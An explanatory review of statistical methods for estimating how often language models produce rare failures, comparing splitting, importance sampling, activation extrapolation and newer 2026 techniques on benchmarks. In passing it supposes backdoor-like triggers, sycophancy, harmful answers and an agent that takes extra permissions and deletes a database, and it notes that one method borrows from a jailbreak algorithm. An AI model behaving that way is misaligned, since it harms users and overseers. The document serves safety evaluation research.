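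They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had shown that 172 of 500 stated properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds. Direct sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172, even with 10 billion samples per property. Both methods estimated zero for the other 328. On image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough for direct sampling to count them.

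These checks are encouraging, but they cover only failures for which the score was a useful guide. The estimate is unbiased only if the samples at each level are perfect, and Webb and colleagues found that rarer failures and larger images needed more random changes. In the two-region example from Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

Splitting can also miss a failure that gives no intermediate signal. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular code, and responds normally to nearly correct codes. The score then stays flat until the whole code is present, so the evaluator can't tell which prompts to copy. An agent that behaves normally until its last action causes the same problem.

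If another route to failure does give a signal, the estimate can be misleadingly precise. Suppose failure A has a probability of 1 in a million and failure B has a probability of 9 in a million. The score rises gradually towards A, but small changes to other inputs never lead to B. With 10,000 starting inputs, the chance that none is a B failure is 91%. In that case, the procedure climbs towards A and gives an estimate of about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate of 10 in a million. If one B failure is present at the start, its copies replace the other inputs and the estimate is near 1 in 10,000, ten times too high.

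A perfect score would be h, the probability that a partial run will end in failure. But Yang and colleagues point out that calculating h includes solving the original problem, and that learning it from ordinary runs requires examples of the failure, which appear only once in every 1/p runs. A judge that returns only yes or no provides no intermediate values.

Webb and colleagues stop a run and report zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, which in one experiment was e^−250, or about 10^−109. A reported zero shows that the run's estimate fell below the threshold, but the true rate could be much higher if the score led away from the failures. Without a proof that the score and the random changes can lead to every kind of failure, the only upper bound comes from the independent inputs drawn at the start. If none of those 10,000 inputs fails, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000,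 however small the splitting estimate is.

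## How accurate are the estimates when the failure depends on a rare input?

Checking an estimate of a rare failure's probability requires a reference probability, which is a value for the same quantity obtained another way. Direct sampling usually takes too much computation to provide one for a large model. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by choosing models small enough to run billions of times, and later researchers have reused their test. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, was the first experimental work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the worst behavior of AI systems.

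The models in this test read a sequence of tokens and give every token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit. At temperature zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. It fails if that token is a particular target chosen in advance. The targets are ordinary tokens with no harmful meaning. The misbehavior rate p is the probability that the model fails on a random input.

The inputs are mostly gibberish, because Wu and Hilton draw the token at each position independently of the others. ARC's plain-language account, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives examples such as strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Wu and Hilton use eight such input distributions and three models, with one, two and four layers (a layer is one round of processing).

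Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs (2^32) from each distribution through the models to get the reference probabilities. For each distribution, they picked 256 targets with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave every estimation method a budget of about 65,536 model runs (2^16). With that budget, direct sampling would find a 1-in-100,000 target at least once in about half of attempts, and a 1-in-a-billion target in about one attempt in 15,000.

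### Two methods that search for failing inputs

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) looks for tokens that raise the target's logit. For each position in the input, the evaluator uses the gradient to approximate how much the logit would change if a different token stood there. Averaging this over many inputs gives a score s_i(x) for token x at position i. If f_i(x) is the token's original probability at that position, its new probability is

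g_i(x) ∝ f_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T)

The constant T controls how strongly the new distribution favors high-scoring tokens. The scores are averages over the new distribution, so the evaluator has to update them as it changes. Finally, the evaluator draws inputs from g, keeps those on which the model outputs the target, and adds up their importance weights.

ITGIS scores each position separately, so it works poorly when tokens matter in combination. If the target wins only when the last two tokens are the same, for example, no token at either position helps by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input, using the target's logit M(x):

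g(x) ∝ f(x) × exp(M(x)/T)

The evaluator can't draw from this distribution directly, so they take a random walk through possible inputs. At each step they pick a token position at random, use the gradient to propose a replacement, and accept or reject it by a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit each input as often as g would draw it. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. A walk of limited length only approximates g, so an MHIS estimate doesn't come with the guaranteed lower bound that importance sampling gives when the draws are exact.

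Both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target. If they do find one, the evaluator can also examine that failure.

### Two methods that extrapolate from ordinary inputs

The alternative, which ARC calls activation extrapolation, is to run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) or its logits, and extrapolate from that distribution to the probability of the failure. This can give an estimate even when no failing input is known.

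The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, and assumes that this gap follows a normal distribution. Suppose the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. The target has the highest logit only when the gap falls to zero, which is five standard deviations below average and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. (Wu and Hilton use a slightly different formula that closely approximates this.) If the standard deviation were 2.1, the estimate would be more than three times as high. The sample also provides little evidence about whether the normal distribution still fits that far from the average, since only about two of the 65,536 inputs would have gaps at least four standard deviations below average.

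Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from just before the model computes its logits. The evaluator records these as a vector for each of n random inputs and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. The evaluator then looks for the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target, and splits each of the n rescaled vectors into a part a along that vector's direction and a remainder b. QLD treats a and b as independent and combines every a with every b. The estimate is the share of the n² combinations that would make the model output the target.

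Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual on 1 input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, a and b are each unusual about six or seven times, but probably never on the same input. Among the 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 have both, so the estimate is 1 in 100 million.

That is correct if a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If b were unusual on one in ten of the inputs with an unusual a, the true rate would be 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate. QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the output. If the output depended almost entirely on a, the failure would require a more extreme value of a than any of the 65,536 inputs contain.

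### How the four methods ranked

In Wu and Hilton's results, both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and depending more on combinations of tokens. The ranking of the methods also varied between input distributions.

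To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton had to decide how bad each error was, which is difficult when the true rates span four orders of magnitude. Ordinary squared error would nearly ignore the rarest targets. A 10% error on a rate of 1 in 100,000 would count over 10,000 times as much as a tenfold overestimate of a rate of 1 in a billion. They therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on r, the true rate divided by the estimate:

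r − ln r − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. When the estimate is off by a factor of 1,000, the loss is 992 if it is too low and 5.9 if it is too high. (ARC's post inverts the ratio, which would penalize overestimates more heavily.) An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance samplers often return zero for the rarest targets.

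Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, where the constant b turns zeros into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on other targets whose reference probabilities they knew. But this adjustment can also remove systematic errors. A method whose estimates were always 100 times too high could get a perfect score with a = 0.01. The ranking therefore measures how informative the estimates are to someone who knows the reference probabilities for similar targets, which an evaluator testing a real model for rare failures doesn't.

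### Scoring the unadjusted estimates

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, score the estimates as they are. They use a new loss function, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The parameter α sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate by the same factor. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 treats both errors equally. The integral then simplifies to

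2√m + 2/√m − 4

where m is the factor by which the estimate is wrong in either direction. The loss is about 3 for a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100 and 59 for a factor of 1,000. An optional third parameter gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, but its value determines how large that loss is. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 when the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000. When they varied ε across four orders of magnitude, the order of the two best methods hardly changed, but the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew. The importance samplers' exact scores therefore mean little, although it is fair to penalize a method for often estimating zero.

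### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimation method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, or activation splitting. Splitting normally copies the inputs that come closest to failure and changes them slightly, which is awkward with text because replacing even one token can be a large change. Activation splitting makes the small changes to activations instead.

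The evaluator first records the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and rescales them much as in QLD. They then assume that the rescaled values are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.

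The procedure then follows the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, starting with 2,000 of the recorded activations. The top 40% survive at each level and are copied, and the procedure tries 900 small random moves on each copy. These moves tend towards activations typical of the assumed distribution. Estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels and more than 40 million proposed moves, but each move requires running only the last step of the model's computation.

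Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and reference probabilities. They chose its settings using targets common enough to check by direct sampling, and held back four of the eight distributions until they had finished developing it. They also fixed a bug that made Wu and Hilton's published QLD code reject some valid candidates for the shortest vector. The table shows the average losses, where lower is better.

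| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both errors (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The importance samplers, which came first in Wu and Hilton's ranking, now come last because many of their estimates are zero. Correcting QLD's code probably also explains some of the change. With equal penalties, activation splitting is clearly best for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as good as QLD for the two-layer model.

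Even the best of these losses, 17, is what a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. The worst errors account for most of the average loss, so most estimates were closer than that. But a developer who needs to know whether a failure happens once in a million or once in 100 million trials could not rely on them.

QLD was least accurate for the rarest targets. For rates of about 1 to 5 in a billion on the one-layer model, its average loss was 139, compared with 18 for activation splitting. An estimate of zero would have had a loss between 33 and 69, so always estimating zero would have scored better than QLD on these targets.

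The comparison also gives the methods unequal amounts of compute. For each target, activation splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. It performs tens of times as many arithmetic operations as the importance samplers, which might have found more failing inputs with more compute.

### Why the best method depends on the penalty

QLD ranks first when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, because it usually overestimates. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, its average loss at α = 2 was between 3.1 and 6.2, equivalent to always overestimating by a factor of between about 60 and 1,300. Activation splitting is usually closer to the true rate but sometimes falls far below it. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low adds as much loss as about 170 estimates 1,000 times too high.

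Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might prefer QLD for this reason, while activation splitting suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem. But a tendency to overestimate gives much weaker assurance than an upper bound. At α = 2, the loss from an overestimate can't exceed about 20, because an estimated rate can't exceed 1 and all the true rates are at least 1 in a billion. QLD's average loss was above 20 in seven of the 24 combinations, so it must have underestimated some targets in each of them. For hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, the average loss was about 14,600, which means that QLD underestimated at least one target by a factor of more than 14,000.

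Activation splitting's large underestimates come mostly from the distribution it assumes for the activations. Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness of that distribution's tails for 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model. The estimate was too low by a factor of 1,000 or more for none of the targets with the thickest tails, one with the default setting, six with thinner tails and 11 with a normal distribution. The choice of tails made little difference for the two other input distributions they checked. An evaluator without reference probabilities would have trouble choosing the right tails, because the recorded activations contain few extreme values.

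Repeating the procedure does not reveal this problem, because a method can give almost the same wrong answer every time. Parulekar and Liu ran activation splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and the five runs usually agreed closely. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, and nearly all of it came from differences between targets.

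The reference probabilities also contain error. A target with a rate of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. At 1 in 100 million, the error is about 15%. These errors are too small to explain losses that correspond to factors of 100 or more, but they affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference values, activation splitting no longer beat QLD consistently with equal penalties, especially on the two-layer model.

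### Making the search faster

Better importance samplers might find failing inputs more often. ARC acknowledges that its samplers are simple and that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. It did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation, which does not depend on finding a failure.

Cao, Betancourt and colleagues make MHIS faster in a workshop poster, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*. Normally, the evaluator runs the whole model on every proposed input before accepting or rejecting it. They add a quick gradient-based test that discards poor proposals before that full run. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy, and they also report reductions on the two-layer and four-layer models.

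A saving of that size allows only about 20% more steps in the same time, which helps little with targets that the search almost never finds. Cao and colleagues also tried both versions of MHIS on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose smallest version has 12 layers, and both gave estimates far from the reference probabilities. They suspect that the estimates were too low because the walk rarely reached the failing inputs within the 65,536-run budget. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on a modern chatbot.

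### From single tokens to real misbehavior

In these tests, the evaluator can specify exactly which inputs are possible, how probable each one is and which output counts as a failure. ITGIS needs this information because it assigns a new probability to each token separately. MHIS could in principle work with more natural inputs generated by another language model, although it would need adapting. ARC notes that QLD and GLD could handle such inputs unchanged, since they need only samples.

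Eshra and colleagues moved towards more natural inputs by applying splitting to prompts generated by a second model. Their procedure, RARETRAP, scores each prompt by how severe the tested model's response is, so it does not need that model's activations. It gives the evaluator an estimate, along with examples of prompts and responses at each level of severity.

The restriction to single tokens is harder to remove. ARC points out that a developer worried about one token could simply block it. The dangerous cases are more likely to involve long answers or a series of actions, such as an agent making and carrying out a plan. ARC suggests using another model as the judge. For example, the evaluator could ask GPT-4 whether the output contains buggy code and count every "yes" as a failure. This defines failure precisely, but QLD and activation splitting also require knowing which activations lead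 to a failure. The last step of the model's computation determines this for a single token, but for a long answer it depends on everything the model goes on to write and on the judge's verdict.

Activation splitting may also reach extreme activations that no possible text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as certification that a model is safe. They add that nobody has tested whether their results hold for models of modern size.

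At one cent for each short chat, testing that with 4.3 billion trials would cost about $43 million for a single input distribution. A developer could instead check the methods on more common failures, but Parulekar and Liu's results suggest that accuracy on those may not carry over to rare ones. On the two-layer model, with equal penalties, QLD had an average loss of 15 for targets more common than about 1 in 2 million, compared with 89 for activation splitting. For targets with rates of about 1 to 5 in a billion, QLD's average loss was 108 and activation splitting's was 18. The order reversed in the same way on the four-layer model, so a developer who chose between the two methods based on the more common targets would have picked the worse one for the rarest.

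## How accurate are the estimates when the failure is a rare output to a given prompt?

Wu and Hilton's models could give only one answer to each input. Four papers from 2026 instead fix a prompt and estimate how often the model fails on it when it chooses tokens at random. This is easier in one respect than estimating a rate over natural prompts, because the model computes the probability of every token it might write. Anyone with access to those probabilities can multiply the ones for an answer's tokens to get the exact probability of that answer, and with it an exact importance weight.

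### A steered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. They make failures more common by steering the copy, which means changing some of its activations while it writes. Stronger steering makes the copy fail more often, but also makes its failures less like those of the original model.

Two adjustments keep the copy closer to the original. One mixes the two models at every token. If α is the share given to the original, the probability of the next token is

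(1 − α) × steered probability + α × original probability

No single token can then multiply the weight by more than 1/α. The other adjustment is to sample from the original model after the first few tokens. The two distributions are identical from that point, so later tokens leave the weight unchanged. With α at one half and a switch after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024. Without the switch, the limit for a 100-token answer would be about 10^30.

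To choose the steering strength, the handover point and α, Angell and colleagues sample answers to a tenth of the queries under randomly chosen settings. They then pick the setting that would have made the failures among those answers most likely, counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight, and use it for every query. This procedure works only if some of the sampled answers are failures, and finding a way to steer the model also requires examples of the behavior.

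For 313 harmful queries and five models, the researchers compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with the failure rate in 10,000 ordinary ones, and most of the estimates were close. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user (sycophancy) or invent facts (hallucination), using 20 questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

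These reference values become unreliable when failures are very rare, which is when the method would be most useful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference run of 10,000 samples contains one failure on average, so the relative error of the reference value is about 100%. Angell and colleagues also leave out queries whose reference value is zero, which distorts the comparison for rarer failures. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the reference run has about a 10% chance of containing a failure. If it contains one, the reference value is at least ten times the true rate. The experiment supports the method down to rates of roughly 1 in 10,000 but provides no reliable check on estimates below that.

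Direct sampling is still affordable at such rates. At one cent per short answer, 10,000 samples for each of 313 queries cost about $31,000, and a 10-to-20-fold saving would reduce that to between $1,600 and $3,100. The saving matters most to a developer who wants to test many queries or many model versions.

### Repeated sampling and rewording

In the reference runs, the ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers sampled per query. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba), but the order reversed after about 1,000. Over 10,000 random answers per query, Llama failed at least once on 74% of the queries and Qwen on 64%. A developer who compared the two using a handful of answers could have wrongly concluded that Llama was safer.

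Importance sampling also made it feasible to test 7,725 paraphrases to study the effect of rewording. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of failure for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the worst paraphrase, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher.

The high estimates have some independent support. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the queries and drew 100 answers to each by ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the queries in their original wording, and to 61% when they were reworded using the paraphrase that importance sampling had ranked as worst. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

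The estimate of 5 in a trillion has no such support. It may be that low only because the steered copy missed the most likely ways for Phi-4 to fail on that wording, so the factor of 300 million could be far too large.

### A copy trained to fail more often

Yang and colleagues build the proposal by training a copy of the model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, requires a surrogate, a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. The evaluator can compute this score even when the model has not failed, so the method does not need examples of the failure.

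In each round, the copy writes a batch of answers. Training then raises the surrogate score while penalizing the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty matters because a proposal that fails often can still give poor estimates. Let r be the share of the copy's answers that fail. Let χ² measure how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failures, with zero meaning that it has multiplied them all by the same factor. With n samples, the relative error is

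√((1 − r + χ²)/(rn))

If half of the copy's answers fail, 100 samples give a relative error of 10% when χ² is zero, but the same accuracy takes 20,100 samples when χ² is 100. Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty throughout training. When the penalty was fixed too low, the copy settled on a few easily found failures and the estimates were far too low. When it was too high, the copy hardly ever failed.

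Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, 246 of which consisted of one chosen token appearing anywhere in the answer. These events are harmless, but their probabilities can be calculated precisely for reference. For each ordinary run, they add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each position, stopping once it appears. The average of this sum over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Each run contributes information about every token in the vocabulary, including those it never produced. With about a million runs, the reference value for an event with probability 4 in a billion had a relative error of 0.74%. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10%.

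The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters (weights), and Gemma-2, a Google model with 2.6 billion. Sixty of the GPT-2 events had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples from the trained copy, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude across these events, so for a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

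Yang and colleagues' main result is that their method used 800 times less computation than direct sampling, even counting training. This was true at every level of accuracy they plotted for single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. For 50-token answers, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time took about 37 minutes on one processor, compared with an estimated 25 days for direct sampling. Direct sampling needs about 3/p runs to reach this accuracy for an event of probability p, as in the rule of three.

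The saving was much smaller for other kinds of events. The table shows results for 10-token answers at the same standard of accuracy. A saving below 1 means the method was less efficient than direct sampling.

| Event | Model | Probability | Saving in samples | Saving in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token | GPT-2 Small | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 250,000-fold | 1,750-fold |
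| Three tokens in a set order | GPT-2 Small | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | GPT-2 Small | 1 in 270,000 | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | GPT-2 Small | 1 in 12,000 | 545-fold | 0.75 |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | Gemma-2 | 1 in 16,000 | 123-fold | 0.87 |

(The last two figures for total computation follow from the timings that Yang and colleagues published.)

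Rarity explains part of the difference, because direct sampling takes more compute as the event gets rarer, while training takes the same amount. But some events are also harder to estimate for other reasons. The event in which three tokens appear in any order took 4,096 samples from the trained copy, while the single-token events took about 350 even though they were much rarer. The copy has to cover every order in which the three tokens can appear.

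The surrogates in these tests were also unusually good. For a single token, the surrogate was the average log probability that the copy gave to that token. An evaluator interested in one token would not need importance sampling, because the method used for the reference values is more accurate. The tests show that training can find a good proposal when the surrogate directly measures the failure.

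A real failure seldom comes with such a score. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, Yang and colleagues suggest using a surrogate score for a necessary step, such as issuing the command. Many of the resulting runs would be false positives, in which the agent lacks the permissions, but these only waste samples. A surrogate that gives low scores to some real failures is worse, because training then steers the copy away from them and the estimate loses coverage. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues used a copy trained to produce the token "connect" to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew both when they added alternatives to that token and when they required further tokens.

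Their choice of error measure also matters. For one token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, the worst result among the tokens shown. Yet this token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling by the usual measure, squared relative error. An underestimate can add at most 1 to that measure, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. Someone assessing a danger would want underestimates to count more than overestimates. Yang and colleagues instead measure errors in orders of magnitude.

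### A random walk through whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a proposal model. They give every answer x a score φ(x) and aim to sample from a distribution that favors high scores:

g(x) ∝ f(x) × exp(bφ(x))

f(x) is the answer's ordinary probability and b controls the strength of the bias. As in Wu and Hilton's MHIS, they sample from g with a random walk (a Markov chain), but the walk moves between answers instead of inputs. At each step they cut the current answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending. If the score rises, they keep the new answer. If the score falls by d, they keep the new answer with probability exp(−bd) and otherwise return to the old one. They repeat this with increasingly strong biases, then combine the samples to estimate how often each score occurs in ordinary use.

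The model writes the new endings, so its token probabilities cancel out of the rule for keeping an answer. An outside evaluator could therefore use the method without access to the model's weights, as long as the developer lets users give the model a partly written answer to continue.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They estimated how often it writes text that is hard to read, as scored by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They compared the walk with direct sampling of about 4 million answers, which used a similar number of tokens. The walk gave estimates for scores orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling could measure, and its confidence intervals in the tail were much narrower relative to the estimates.

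Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference values for the rarest scores. When they doubled the number of steps, some of those estimates changed by almost 100%, so they claim only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. The samples also showed that many of the stories with extreme scores were highly repetitive. One was about a character called "Trurururu". A string of repeated syllables counts as one very long word, so the formula rates it as difficult.

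Yang and colleagues later tried the method on five of their single-token events, for which they had reference values. For a token with a probability of 1 in 1,600, the walk's estimate was within 3% of the reference. For one at 1 in 87,000, it was 35% too low. The walk never produced the other three tokens, whose probabilities ranged from 1 in 560,000 to 1 in 69 million, so it estimated zero for each. Iterative Unalignment used somewhat less computation, and its estimates were within 36% of the reference for all five.

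The comparison is a little unfair to the random walk. Yang and colleagues fixed the strengths of the bias in advance and allowed 128,000 answers per event, while Dorman and colleagues had generated about 8 million for their readability study. For the token at 1 in 87,000, the walk produced the event only about six times as often as ordinary sampling would, which suggests that the bias was too weak. A stronger bias or a longer run might have found the rarer tokens. A more worrying problem is that a walk can pass the standard check for convergence without ever reaching the event, because the check compares separate chains with one another, and chains that have all missed the event can still agree.

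### Copying partial answers from the original model

The most recent of the four methods, the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues, is a form of splitting. The original model writes all the text, and the evaluator decides which partly written answers to continue. Suppose the evaluator starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After some tokens, the evaluator pauses and sorts the answers into bins by how likely each seems to end in failure. If 10 answers seem more likely to fail than the other 990, they go in a separate bin, and the evaluator draws 500 copies from each bin. Each copy of the 10 now has a weight of 1/50,000, which keeps their total weight at 1%. The copies of the other 990 share the remaining 99%.

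The model then continues all 1,000 answers, and the evaluator may repeat the sorting several times. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. If 50 of the promising copies fail and no others do, the estimate is 50/50,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator chooses the bins. If a bin has total weight W and receives n copies, each draw selects an answer of weight w with probability w/W and gives the copy a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of that answer's copies is

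n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

Copying therefore leaves every answer's expected weight unchanged, and the model's own random choices determine how each copy continues. The weights always add up to 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1, whereas an importance sampling estimate can.

The choice of bins affects the variance. Liu and colleagues show that with many answers the estimate is approximately normal. Each bin at each checkpoint adds an amount proportional to

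(π²/α) × (U + V)

where π is the bin's ordinary probability and α is its share of the copies. U measures how much the chance of failure changes, on average, while the model writes the next stretch of text. V measures how much that chance differs among answers in the same bin, and would be zero if the bins sorted the answers perfectly.

The formula also shows when copying increases the variance. Suppose nearly all answers fall into one bin (π close to 1), that bin gets half of the copies, and the failures come from it. The factor π²/α is then about 2, so the bin contributes about twice as much variance as it would without copying. With ten bins and equal shares, it would contribute about ten times as much. Liu and colleagues derive a condition for when their method beats direct sampling. These results apply to large ensembles. With too few answers, the estimate for a very rare failure will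 usually be zero, even though it is unbiased.

Liu and colleagues sort the answers by the model's activations or by a score computed from the partial text. They cite evidence that activations can indicate early on whether the finished answer will be safe, in which case nothing would need to be trained. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on several safety-related tasks, including toxic stories, with both small models and modern large ones.

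Yang and colleagues' test of a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which ARC had suggested as an improvement on its own samplers, gives some reason for caution about copying partial answers. This method copies partial answers that look promising, but has no bins to reserve places for the rest. On ten single-token events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, it was on average slightly less efficient than direct sampling, because the copies came to descend from only a few beginnings. The weighted ensemble's bins should reduce this problem, but they cannot remove it if the signal used to sort partial answers is poor.

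The weighted ensemble lets the evaluator change the definition of failure after sampling. Its final answers are a weighted sample from the original model, so the evaluator can score them with a new judge and still get an unbiased estimate. By contrast, answers from a proposal trained for one kind of failure may contain hardly any examples of another.

### How the methods compare

The table shows what the four methods require and the kinds of model and failure they have been used on.

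| Method | Models | Type of failure | Known failures needed? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | 1 billion to 14 billion parameters | Harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination | Yes | Activations and token probabilities |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Chosen tokens, profanity score | No, but needs a surrogate | Model weights |
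| Random walk (Dorman and colleagues) | 8 million parameters | Hard-to-read text, very likely or unlikely text | No, but needs a graded score | Continuations of partial answers |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Small models and modern large ones | Safety-related tasks such as toxic stories | No, but needs a signal for sorting | Continuations, and activations if used for sorting |

The estimates have been checked against reference values at the lowest probabilities for the least realistic failures. Yang and colleagues have reference values down to 1 in a billion for single tokens, but only to about 1 in a million for combinations of tokens and 1 in 16,000 for profanity. Angell and colleagues studied harmful answers, for which the useful reference values stop near 1 in 10,000. The random walk has been accurate to within about a third at 1 in 87,000, again for a single token. A developer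 who used any of these methods to claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100 million answers would be relying on accuracy measured on a different kind of event. The claim would also be an estimate and not an upper bound, because nobody has shown that these methods reach every kind of failure.

### Why long outputs are harder

Estimates from the steered and trained copies both rely on importance weights, which become less stable as the output gets longer because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. Suppose that among failures each ratio typically varies by about 10%, independently of the others. Each token then adds about 0.01 to the variance of the log weight. If the log weight is roughly normal with variance v, reaching a given accuracy takes about e^v times as many failures as it would with equal weights.

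For an answer of 50 tokens, this factor is about 1.6. For 1,000 tokens it is about 22,000, and for 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write in one run, it is about 10^43. Text that the agent only reads, such as the prompt, adds nothing to the weight, but a reasoning model's hidden reasoning counts even if the judge receives only the final answer.

Yang and colleagues found no such collapse up to 50 tokens, the longest answers they tried. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained copy needed about 350 samples for 10-token answers, 255 for 30 tokens and 1,100 for 50. They suggest that penalizing the copy at every token helped. But keeping e^v below 10 over 10,000 tokens would require each token's ratio to vary by no more than about 1.5%, and a copy that close to the original at every token might not fail much more often than the original.

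Angell and colleagues hand the output back to the original model early, which avoids the problem when the first few tokens largely determine the outcome. That may be true when an answer begins by agreeing to a harmful request, but it is less likely when an agent works normally for hours and then deletes a database. An evaluator might instead alter the agent's behavior only at a few critical decisions, but would have to know in advance which ones were critical. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and long conversations, but their experiments cover neither.

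The random walk and the weighted ensemble avoid these products of ratios but have other difficulties with long runs. The random walk discards most of a run's progress towards failure if it cuts near the beginning, and changes little if it cuts near the end. The weighted ensemble can copy the right runs only if signs of the coming failure appear early enough.

### What the judge sees

A proposal also changes the outputs that the judge assesses. Developers usually check a judge on answers from ordinary models. An altered copy may write garbled text, or text that sounds harmful but contains nothing useful, and the judge may mistakenly count that text as a failure.

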